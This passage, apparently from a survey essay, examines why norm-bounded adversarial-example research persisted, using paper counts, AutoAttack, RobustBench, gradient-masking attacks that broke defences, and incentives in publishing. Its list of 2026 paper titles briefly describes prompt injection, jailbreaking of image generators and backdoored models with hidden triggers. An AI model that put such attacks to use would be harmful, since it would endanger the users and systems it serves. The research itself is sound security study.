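The estimate for 2024 was deliberately conservative. If the true total was 9,000, the averages become 5.0 papers a day before that date and 7.5 after it. With either total, the number of papers per day grew severalfold after 2019 and has stayed at roughly seven to nine since 2024. There were 220 papers in July 2026 and 226 in August, or about 7.2 a day, but two summer months are too few to show a decline.

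These long averages hide changes from year to year. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) tracks yearly numbers for one small part of the field, attacks on models that work with tables of data such as bank records. It found that the number of papers rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. The publication venues listed in the review account for only 44 papers. Yet many of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues worked with inputs closer in size to a row in a table than to a photograph.

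### What the lists count

The totals are not good evidence that norm-bounded research persisted, because they count much more than norm-bounded papers. Carlini (2018), on a page of recommended reading, called his list unfiltered and required only that a paper be mainly about adversarial examples or use them extensively. Lorenz (2024), who modelled a parallel list on Carlini's, kept this requirement and warned that he could not guarantee to have found everything. Lists compiled this way include papers whose attackers change pixels by 8/255, wear printed glasses or rewrite malware, as well as the critique by Gilmer and colleagues.

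The Waseda list selects papers using word statistics. A method called TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a paper and the fewer other papers use it. A logistic regression fitted to Carlini's 13,697 entries multiplies these weights by learned coefficients, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The list includes every new paper with a probability of 40% or more.

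On papers held back from the fitting, the classifier ranked a paper from Carlini's list above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. Many of the papers it accepts could still be irrelevant, because papers on adversarial examples are rare on arXiv. Suppose that one paper in sixty is relevant, and that the classifier accepts all of those and 1% of the rest. It would then accept 0.59 irrelevant papers for every relevant one, so about 37% of the accepted papers would be irrelevant. The real error rate could be higher or lower.

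The titles from August 2026, with their scores, show the range:

- *RL-FAT* (98%) is about adversarial training, and *Robust CurveMoE* (82%) is about defending against several norms at once.
- *REPLICANT* (99%) is about evading malware detectors, and *AdvTiles* (83%) is about clothing that hides its wearer from cameras that detect people.
- *TOFD* (94%) is about poisoned training, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (96%) is about models that an attacker has trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears.
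- *COPA* (86%) is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. *Mind the Gap* (81%) is about jailbreaking image generators.
- *AdvFD* (41%) is about improving image generators, and seems to use the word "adversarial" in a different sense.

More than 50 of the 226 titles mention jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning or backdoors. A higher cut-off would not remove them all, because *TOFD* and *Low-ASR Backdoors* are among the 40 papers that scored at least 90%. Removing the same share of papers across the whole year would lower the average from 8.0 papers a day to about 6.2. That would be lower than in 2024–25, unless Carlini's list contained a similar share of such papers.

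Only five of the August titles mention adversarial training or a norm. This doesn't give the number of norm-bounded papers either, because it is seldom clear from a title what the attacker is allowed to do. *Corrupting Attention* (96%), for example, is about evading object detectors, but the title doesn't show whether the attack has a perturbation budget.

### Looking for a narrower count

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of norm-bounded papers alone. The closest figures come from *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences. To find defences, the researchers crawled 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and trained a simple classifier, which narrowed them to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o reduced these to 1,652 that might concern defences. The researchers then chose 211 by hand, keeping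 only defences that had published code and differed from one another.

The 211 papers are therefore a selection, but the 1,652 are useful for estimating how much of the literature concerns defences. By this count, about one paper in six on adversarial examples does, so most of the literature lies outside the complaint of Gilmer and colleagues, who criticised only defence papers. The rest may include new attacks, theory and surveys, some of which make the same assumptions about attackers. A language model sorted the papers, and its errors could have made this share too high or too low.

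About one paper in sixty in the crawl was on the subject. This is only a rough estimate of its share of research, because the crawl probably covered only some fields. arXiv grew by about a million papers between the end of 2014 and the start of 2022, far more than the 612,495 in the crawl. The figure is also an average over ten years, so it doesn't show whether the share rose or fell.

The literature's share of all machine-learning papers would be a better test of persistence than its paper count, because machine learning as a whole expanded during these years. A literature that went from one paper a day to eight between 2019 and 2026 increased its share only if machine-learning papers on arXiv grew less than eightfold. No published series seems to compare the two growth rates.

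Norm-bounded work could have shrunk from nearly the whole field to about a quarter of it without any fall in the number of papers. At one paper a day, the whole field would have produced 31 papers in August 2019. Even if all of those were norm-bounded, 31 norm-bounded papers in August 2026, or 14% of the 226 on the list, would equal that output. If the 2019 rate was two a day, the share needed is 27%. Judging by the August 2026 titles, 31 is plausible, but the titles aren't enough to confirm it.

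Surveys suggest that norms remained the usual way to measure changes to images. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reported that most publications used them, with growing interest in other measures. One was the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness has to move and how far, so shifting an image by one pixel is a small change. In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat still wrote in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that most work had concentrated on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. Their remark covers the whole period since 2013, so it could hide a recent change, and neither paper counted publications.

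### What the leading security conferences published

Security researchers should be the most likely to ask what a real attacker would do, so their conferences are a good place to look for a response to the criticism. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study of phishing pages showed attackers using much simpler methods, also analysed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021.

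| What the papers did | Share of the 88 (%) |
|---|---|
| Tested only neural networks | 89 |
| Ran experiments on benchmarks | 80 |
| Focused on images | 63 |
| Studied evasion | 52 |
| Tested real systems | 20 |

All of these papers appeared after the critique of July 2018, although work on some may have begun earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues had faulted that critique for dealing mostly with images and neural networks, which are only part of machine learning's uses. Their own figures show that security researchers also favored images and neural networks. A benchmark can be realistic, as when it is a collection of real phishing pages, so the low share of papers that tested real systems is more informative than the share that used benchmarks.

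Of the 88 papers, 46 dealt with evasion and 55 with images, so between 13 and 46 dealt with both. The four conferences together therefore published at most about 15 papers a year on norm-bounded attacks on images. The field was already producing more than 365 papers a year in 2019, so the debate among security specialists covered only a small part of what researchers wrote.

Research also moved somewhat in the direction critics wanted. Apruzzese and colleagues noticed more papers in which the attacker ignores the model and targets other parts of the system. Their sample ends in 2021, so it can't show whether this continued.

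### Norm-bounded papers in 2026

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives three reasons to continue norm-bounded research: robustness to small changes is a foundation for other kinds of robustness, similarity of meaning can't be put into a formula, and norm-bounded robustness gives models other desirable properties. The paper concedes that the practical effect of this research is unclear, since companies keep deploying vulnerable models and few have adopted certified defences.

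Papers from 2026 differ in how much they rely on such reasons. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) proposed a new way to measure robustness under four norms, including $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. One co-author, Biggio, has classed norm-bounded work among toy problems. The introduction gives a practical reason, that reliable measurement is critical for deployment, but describes no attacker who would keep to a norm.

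Their objection is to testing at a single budget. They look instead for the smallest change that makes a model fail on each image, which is the search Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. From these distances they work out the robust accuracy at every budget at once:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of images whose smallest harmful change is larger than } \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the smallest changes that fool one model on five images are 1, 3, 9, 10 and 11 brightness levels, and those that fool another are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7. At a budget of four levels, the first model scores 60% and the second 100%. At eight levels, the first still scores 60% but the second drops to 0%. A ranking at one budget would therefore mislead someone who needed the other. In the team's experiments on CIFAR-10, changing the $\ell_2$ budget moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

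Scionis and colleagues guard against weak attacks by combining several attacks and dividing a fixed amount of computation among them. Under $\ell_2$, their combination matched or beat the standard set of attacks on 12 of 13 defences. This improves the measurement a good deal but doesn't address the relevance critique, because a one-pixel shift still counts as a large change on a curve drawn for a norm.

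Shirian and colleagues instead justify using a norm on the grounds that it lets researchers compare attacks and models reproducibly. They cite earlier doubts about norms as a security model and present their work as a way of evaluating attacks. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended something similar for researchers who wanted to keep studying the problem.

Their experiment concerns the $\ell_1$ norm, which limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. Their $\ell_1$ budget of 4 for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker move four values from 0 to 1 or about 127 values by eight brightness levels each. Attacks usually concentrate the change on a few values. The team added a cap on the change to any one value and lowered it step by step.

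The experiments covered 18 combinations of attack, ordinary network and dataset. In each, a cap of 32 levels or less on any single change kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The largest single change fell by 80% in the median case, so the attacks had not needed their conspicuous changes. However, the cap has to apply during the search. Trimming the changes to fit after an attack had finished gave a success rate up to 88 percentage points lower.

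Two of the three authors list themselves as independent researchers. People without a laboratory or an industry partner can do this kind of work because the datasets and attack programs are public. A study like the one on the phishing detector needs a company willing to share its logs.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, begin with the older kind of motivation, that errors could be catastrophic in medical imaging, autonomous driving and security monitoring. Their second reason is interpretability. A model that changes its answer when a person sees no change can't be relying on features that people recognise, so its decisions are hard to explain. This reason applies even if there is no attacker.

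Khan and colleagues' classifier compares an image with a typical example of each category, called a prototype, and picks the nearest. If the distances to the prototypes are measured on the image itself, they give a guaranteed radius. For photographs, though, a neural network must first convert the image into a more useful list of numbers, and it may turn a tiny change in the image into a huge change in the list. They prove that if the network stretches distances near an image by at most a factor $L$, a guaranteed radius of $\varepsilon$ after the conversion becomes $\varepsilon / L$ in the original image. For example, with a radius of 2 and a factor of 4, the image may change by up to 0.5 without changing the classification.

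They train the network to respect the limit by checking random points near each training image. Because the limit may fail at points they did not check, they describe the resulting robustness as measured rather than guaranteed. On handwritten digits, their model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the networks trained without the limit nearly always failed.

Their other tests used CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, so the experiments included no medical scans, traffic scenes or security recordings. Gilmer and colleagues had described the same gap between introductions and experiments eight years earlier.

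Research continues even on the smallest version of the problem, the one-pixel attack, in which the attacker may change a single pixel by any amount (a very tight $\ell_0$ limit). *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 selected studies of this and similar attacks, published between 2017 and 2026. It rates most of them as reproducible but finds their methods uneven.

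## Leaderboards, fixed budgets and the record of broken defences

By the end of 2017, researchers working on norm-bounded adversarial examples had a standard dataset and a standard perturbation budget, but no standard way to test a defence. Each team chose an attack, ran it on its own network and reported the remaining accuracy. A weak attack makes any network look robust, so many of the reported scores were far too high. The common test introduced in 2020 may be one reason the research continued for so long.

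### Why so many defences failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from the 2018 programme of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each had been presented as able to withstand a white-box attacker, but without a proof. Using the norm and budget chosen in each paper, they broke six of the defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the partly broken one, which was for handwritten digits. The two that held up both used adversarial training, and one was the network of Mądry and colleagues.

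All seven broken defences relied on gradient masking, the effect that had made Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier look robust. Under gradient masking, images that fool the network still exist, but the gradient no longer leads the attacker to them.

Some defences cause this by putting a step function in front of the network. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with ten ones and zeros. In an example from Carlini's 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, 0.13 becomes 1100000000 and 0.97 becomes 1111111111. Raising a value from 0.13 to 0.15 leaves the encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the usual budget lets an attacker raise 0.18 to 0.21, which turns another 0 into a 1. Athalye's team used the real encoding to compute the network's answers and a smooth approximation to compute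 the gradient. With this gradient, they reduced the accuracy of a network that used the encoding without adversarial training to 0%.

Randomness has a similar effect. If a defence alters each picture at random before classifying it, the gradient for one alteration may be useless for the next, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many alterations. Other defences pass each picture through a long loop of calculations that makes the gradient vanish or grow out of control. The attackers avoided this problem by searching only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged.

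One sign of gradient masking is that random guessing finds errors that a gradient attack misses, which means the gradient is misleading. Another is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the picture. Such an attack should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture, so a failure means its search is faulty.

Defences kept failing after these warnings. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reported that he, Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry spent two months on thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. He had expected clear progress since 2018. All but three of the papers had tried an adaptive attack, but the attempts were too weak. The defences often failed because they made gradient descent difficult, although the papers argued at length that this did not explain their results.

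The team picked defences that looked interesting and would make good teaching examples, so thirteen failures out of thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. The failures do show that acceptance by a leading conference was weak evidence that a defence worked.

### A fixed attack for every defence

Carlini and eight colleagues published detailed advice on testing defences in 2019, but *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that even teams who tried to follow it could get the evaluation wrong. The paper introduced AutoAttack, a program that attacks every network in the same way and leaves the user no settings to choose.

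They began by fixing two weaknesses in PGD. Ordinary PGD moves each value by a fixed step, and the best step size differs between networks. AutoAttack's version starts with a step of twice the budget, or 16 brightness levels for a budget of 8. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and goes back to the best image so far if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check, or if the search has stalled.

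The other weakness is in the usual loss, cross-entropy, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. Its gradient shrinks as the probability of the true category approaches 1. If there are two categories, and the right one scores 3 and the wrong one 1, the probability of the right category is 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability is now only about $10^{-87}$ below 1. A computer using standard precision rounds that difference to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero.

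Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{w - t}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

Here $t$ is the score of the true category, $w$ is the highest score of any wrong category, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the true category scores 3 and the other two score 1 and 0, the loss is $-2/3$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives $-200/300$, the same loss. The attack succeeds once the loss is above zero.

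AutoAttack runs four attacks:

1. The improved PGD with cross-entropy.
2. The improved PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at one wrong category at a time, for nine categories. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong answer.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces each of the nine wrong answers.
4. Square Attack, which ignores gradients, makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

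An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly before the attacks and after all four. The variety matters because a defence that stops one attack may not stop another. One network by Xiao and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB did not lower its accuracy, but the two PGD attacks lowered it to 40.0% and 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and the four together to 18.5%.

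Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. They got a lower score than the original paper reported for all but one, and in that case the difference was 0.03 points. The score dropped by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. The table gives five of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, for networks by Mądry's team, Carmon and colleagues, Rice and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, and Wang and Zhang.

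| Network | Reported robust accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 36.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58 | 53.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.0 |

Of the five networks, those by Zhang and Xu and by Wang and Zhang had the highest reported scores, and Mądry's had the lowest. Under AutoAttack, the first two come last. The published scores would have misled a researcher deciding in early 2020 which idea to build on, and this is the best argument for a common test. AutoAttack needed no adjustment for any of these networks and used about as much computation as the original evaluations had on average.

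### How RobustBench works

In October 2020, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. Earlier attempts had not lasted. Contests in 2017 and 2018 had closing dates, so they recorded only the best defences at the time. The RobustML website relied on volunteers to attack the defences it listed, and too few did.

The leaderboard uses the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (pictures of the same size in 100 categories) and ImageNet. The budget for both CIFAR collections is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm or 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and for ImageNet it is 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Croce and colleagues chose these norms because they were the most studied, and took the budgets from earlier papers. Separate rankings cover common image corruptions, which involve no attacker.

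To enter, a team needs a publicly available paper and must share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The network must also meet three conditions, each of which rules out a common cause of gradient masking:

- Its gradient with respect to the input must generally not be zero.
- It must give the same answer every time it sees the same input.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

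The maintainers acknowledge that these conditions may bias the leaderboard, but they chose reliable scores over accepting more kinds of defence. The rule that a model must always give the same answer for the same input excludes randomised smoothing. The format also excludes defences outside the classifier, such as the system that Eykholt's team built to detect series of similar queries.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so it prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. Xiao's network triggered this warning, and its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. The leaderboard shows the lower figure whenever someone finds a stronger attack.

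Anyone can also download many of the networks from RobustBench, which has helped researchers study robustness as a scientific question. Croce and colleagues used the collection to examine calibration, meaning whether a network that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. The average calibration error of the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, mostly because the robust networks were underconfident. Before the collection existed, such a comparison required finding dozens of networks in different formats and making them run together.

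### Seven years of scores on CIFAR-10

These are some of the leading results at a budget of 8/255, all measured with AutoAttack. The figures for 2017 and 2019 come from Croce and Hein, those for 2020 and 2021 from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the latest from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares every adversarially trained network on RobustBench with ordinary ones.

| Date | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
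|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Robust accuracy rose by 31 points in seven years, and half of that gain came in the first two. The gain did not require replacing adversarial training. In 2021 the best networks were still trained with variants of Mądry's method, using more data and adjustments such as stopping training early.

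The networks of Carmon, Gowal and Rebuffi all used training images from outside CIFAR-10. Rebuffi's team also trained a network with synthetic images instead of outside photographs, and it reached 64.6%. The networks had become very large by then. Gowal's and Rebuffi's teams both used WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each about 16 times as wide as in the basic design. Amini's team used 94 layers of the same width.

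For a security engineer, 75% is still a poor score. Of every 100 pictures, the best network misclassifies about six without an attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 18. Carlini's 2019 talk, crediting Evans, compared standards across fields. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attack that should succeed with probability $2^{-128}$ succeeds with probability $2^{-127}$. He put the target at $2^{-32}$ for ordinary computer systems and at $2^{-1}$ for machine learning, where a defence counted as working if it stopped half of the attacks.

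It is also unclear how high the score can go. Croce and colleagues chose budgets at which the true label should stay the same, but an automatic test cannot check this for each altered image. If an attack within the budget makes a frog look like something else to people, a network that changes its answer has not made a mistake, and 100% is the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) studied this limit using a test on people and scaling laws, which are formulas for how a score changes as a network or its training set grows.

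Bunzel objects that the leaderboard compares robust networks only with each other, which hides how much accuracy is lost in making them robust. The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 0.5%, compared with 6.4% for Amini's, nearly thirteen times as high. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. For many of them he had to use a similar design because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary version.

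A high rank also depends heavily on the choice of norm. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences under four norms. The network that did best under $\ell_\infty$, by Gowal and colleagues, classified 66.5% of 1,000 images correctly at a budget of 8/255, but only 9.1% under an $\ell_1$ budget of 12. A network that Jiang and colleagues had trained against $\ell_1$ attacks scored 35.5% under the $\ell_\infty$ budget and 52.0% under the $\ell_1$ budget. RobustBench ranks Gowal's network far ahead of Jiang's for $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, but has no $\ell_1$ ranking, where Jiang's network would have the advantage.

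### Whether the fixed budget kept researchers on the problem

A fixed budget makes research easier to do and to publish. Two defences tested on the same images with the same attack have directly comparable scores. Testing takes little work, because a researcher can download a robust network with two lines of code and test it with a few more. The researcher can also easily explain to a reviewer that a defence scored higher than the last paper's, whether or not anyone outside the field needs the improvement.

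Researchers commonly tested new attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network. According to Croce and colleagues, by October 2021 the best attack on it was 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second best, which was 0.04 ahead of the third. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so these leads amount to three and four images. Croce and colleagues warned that attacks might be overfitting to this one network and recommended testing on many.

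Reaching the top of a leaderboard with a defence takes much more computation, because adversarial training needs several times as much as ordinary training and the leading networks were already very large in 2020. So the people who can take part with little computation are mainly those who attack existing networks, analyse them or train small ones.

RobustBench cannot have started the research, since the field had over 1,000 papers by August 2019, more than a year before the leaderboard appeared. Researchers had also agreed on the dataset and budget that Croce and colleagues later made official in RobustBench. Five of the nine ICLR defences that Athalye's team tested in 2018 used CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

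The number of entries also suggests that competition for leaderboard places explains little of the research's persistence by itself. The rankings for norm-bounded attacks listed 101 networks in 2021, and Bunzel counted 186 in 2026. The $\ell_2$ ranking for CIFAR-10 grew only from 18 to 20. *AutoAdvExBench* found 1,652 papers that might concern defences. Even if every network on RobustBench came from a different paper, the leaderboard would cover only about one in nine of those papers. Many of the others may have used the same budget without submitting a network, so that convention could have had more influence than the rankings.

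Researchers also kept publishing after the leaderboard stopped changing, which suggests that reaching the top was not their main aim. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no network on it from later than 2024, yet new papers on adversarial examples have kept appearing at seven to nine a day. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainers may have stopped adding entries and the daily count includes many papers that have nothing to do with norms.

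The research may also have persisted because the problem stayed hard. The best accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 reached 99.4% in 2019 and 99.5% in 2020, which left almost nothing to gain, but the best networks still get a quarter of the images wrong under attack. Researchers could therefore show progress on the robust version long after the ordinary version was finished. A benchmark with room for improvement attracts work even if nobody ranks the results, and the leaderboard's history doesn't separate this effect from the effect of ranking.

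There is better evidence that the fixed budget influenced which version of the problem people worked on. In 2021 Croce and colleagues planned to add rankings for other threat models once the field had widely accepted them, and named sparse changes, adversarial patches, several norms at once and attacks unseen in training as candidates. In 2026 Bunzel still found only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ rankings for norm-bounded attacks. Waiting for wide acceptance is sensible for maintainers who want to avoid arbitrary choices, but it favours threat models that are already popular. A new threat model needs many papers before it gets a ranking, and those papers are harder to publish without one.

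Scionis's team found a possible trace of this concentration. With three times as many queries, their combinations of attacks came closer to the best known result by 1.12 percentage points under $\ell_1$ and 0.28 under $\ell_\infty$. They suggest that $\ell_\infty$ attacks are nearly saturated because so many people have used that norm for testing and training. The norm was popular before RobustBench existed, so the leaderboard may have reinforced the concentration but did not create it.

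Their paper also shows that critics of the common test still find it useful. They argue against ranking defences at one budget, yet they took many of their networks from RobustBench and compared their own method with AutoAttack. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, their method, with 12,000 queries per image, matched or beat AutoAttack on 5 of 13 networks, but AutoAttack found slightly more errors on average.

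Schwinn and colleagues blame the pursuit of target metrics for much of the field's slow progress, but they recommend leaderboards and standard benchmarks for work on language models, which has no test as dependable as AutoAttack. The two views are compatible. Before 2020, misleading scores came from teams testing their own defences, and AutoAttack corrected many of those scores in a single paper. RobustBench could not correct the choice of problem, and its maintainers did not claim that it did. They wrote that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because the threat models they test may not be realistic.

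## Publication incentives and doctoral timelines

Researchers in the field have offered explanations for why people chose to build the defences that RobustBench ranks, and most concern what gets published. Economists and sociologists have measured how scientists in other fields choose and change their topics. Applying that evidence to norm-bounded research involves some guesswork, because nobody collected it for that purpose.

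### Testimony from inside the field

In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini divided research into work that identifies new problems and work that solves known ones. He urged his audience to attack and defend real systems, because that would show them where their tools fail. The advice implies that he thought the field spent too much effort on known problems. He did not count papers, so this is one well-placed person's impression of the balance.

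Carlini judged attacks by whether they contained a new idea, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic threat model. He proposed content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets. Someone attacking a malware detector can make almost no queries and knows neither the model nor its features, and Carlini added that $\ell_p$ limits don't matter there. He also said he did not care whether a defence was robust, only whether the field learned something new. A paper whose main result is a higher score on CIFAR-10 would often fail that standard.

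Carlini returned to the subject in 2022, with less patience, in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. Image generators had improved so much since 2014 that one of them could draw a corgi in sunglasses cycling through Times Square, while classifiers still had the flaw researchers reported in 2013. He did not think the difficulty of building defences fully explained this, since ciphers are hard to build too. He wrote that cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, which he called "basically perfect", while his own field, after more than six years, "can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads".

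That remark concerns publishing as much as technique. Carlini also told the audience that the field had become very good at evaluating defences correctly when researchers tried hard. If undergraduates could find the flaws, the people who wrote and reviewed the papers probably could have found them too. But researchers who break their own defence before submitting it lose the paper they planned to publish.

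He gave an example in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, while looking back on 2024. A defence for image classifiers had appeared at one of the top security conferences, and he broke it in an hour or two. He worked through a list of faults he had seen before until he found the one that made the gradients vanish. He described this as engineering, not new science.

Carlini thought that papers he co-wrote had probably broken more defences against adversarial examples than everyone else's papers combined. If so, most researchers found little reward in checking other people's defences. His own explanation is that he enjoys the work and gets to it before others do, but he also remarked that people who know an attack is easy don't write papers to say so.

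Eykholt and colleagues blame reviewers, though for being too strict with defences. They describe a chain of consequences:

1. So many defences have failed that reviewers distrust new ones.
2. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand existing attacks and future ones, and often suspect that the team tested it too little, even without evidence.
3. The review period is too short for the extra experiments that would satisfy them, so they reject the paper.
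4. If the paper does get in, a specialist may break the defence later and undo the achievement.
5. Researchers therefore have little motivation to work on defences.

They think attack papers face much looser standards, and that a vague description of how an attack might happen in the real world is often enough. They also looked at IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and found that all 31 of its defences against evasion either alter the model or filter its inputs, and none monitors the attacker's behaviour. A team that proposed monitoring would have to answer a reviewer who assumes that a knowledgeable attacker can get around it.

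Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers keep using the standard threat model because papers that assume it get accepted. They support this with one example, an attack on hospital software, and give no acceptance rates for papers that assume the model and papers that don't. Comparing those rates would be a fairly direct test of the argument.

Strict reviewers can still let through a steady flow of broken defences if they can't reliably tell good defences from bad ones. Suppose 100 teams submit defences and five of these work. Reviewers accept two of the five and 19 of the other 95. They have rejected 79 papers, which feels strict to anyone submitting, yet 19 of the 21 accepted defences are broken. A reviewer would need to run attacks to do much better, and few have the time.

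The simplest explanation comes from a forum post. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* attributes the topic's popularity to fun and one short equation. Its anonymous writer, who calls this speculation about other people's motives, adds that the papers are funny, because a tiny change produces an absurd answer, and comforting, because people don't make the same mistake. The part about the equation is plausible. A new student can start on CIFAR-10 without knowing any application, whereas a student who wants to study malicious PDFs must first learn how PDF files work and how to check that an altered file still does harm.

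### What it costs a scientist to change direction

Hill and colleagues found that researchers who move to a different research community are less successful at publishing and receive fewer citations. They call this the pivot penalty, and their evidence suggests that these researchers leave expertise, reputation and professional contacts behind. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* whether doctoral applicants, who have less to leave behind, also face this penalty.

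One study covered all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The study estimated the distance between the two subjects from the text of about ten million abstracts. This distance is zero for applicants who stayed in the same subject and averaged 0.305 among those who changed.

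Xiang and colleagues compared applicants to the same programme in the same year and adjusted for grades, test scores and background. A change of subject of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a typical 15.0%, about the same effect as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Having a recommender who worked in the new subject seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although on their main measure this could have been due to chance.

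Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average change of subject graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. The resulting delay depends on when students usually finish. It would be about seven months if students were equally likely to finish at any time and took five years on average, but about six weeks if nobody finished in the first four years and the average student then needed one more. The two groups had similar numbers of publications and citations.

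These penalties are small, and a student who changes topics within computer science may not face them at all. On Xiang and colleagues' measure, someone with a computer science degree who starts a computer science doctorate has a distance of zero, whether they study 8/255 perturbations or phishing pages. The penalty could be larger for established researchers, but a student choosing a first topic in 2019 had little expertise to lose.

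The evidence on established researchers also conflicts. *Become a better you* (2021) compared each scientist's early papers with their later ones. The further scientists had moved from their original direction, the more likely their later papers were to receive more citations, and the larger the increase. The paper notes that scientists may move to popular fields where every paper receives more citations. Survivorship bias could also explain part of the result, since scientists who moved and then stopped publishing would have no later papers to compare.

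Career stage may matter too. According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists changed topic less often than others in the first 12 years of their careers and more often afterwards. This doesn't prove that staying with one topic makes young researchers productive, since some probably switched because they struggled to get results in their first one. Still, a student who looks at successful recent graduates will mostly see people who stayed with one topic.

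Funding can persuade scientists to change research topics, but it takes a lot of money. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sets aside roughly $2–3 million at a time for narrow topics such as treatments for opioid abuse. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of NIH budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

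Myers then estimated how much money it takes for a scientist to change direction, using the amount each call for applications offered, its similarity to the scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. By his estimate, a scientist would want about $4 million in expected funding before changing direction by 30%, a common size of change in his data. The NIH's usual grants are much smaller.

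The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the published study, reports that similarity to past work outweighs money in scientists' decisions to apply for grants. Funding calls in the top percentile of similarity to a scientist's work had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as calls at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the cost of a qualitatively small change in research direction at an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the final paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no dollar figure but still describes the switching costs as large. It adds that they may be worth paying because more productive scientists tend to pursue these grants.

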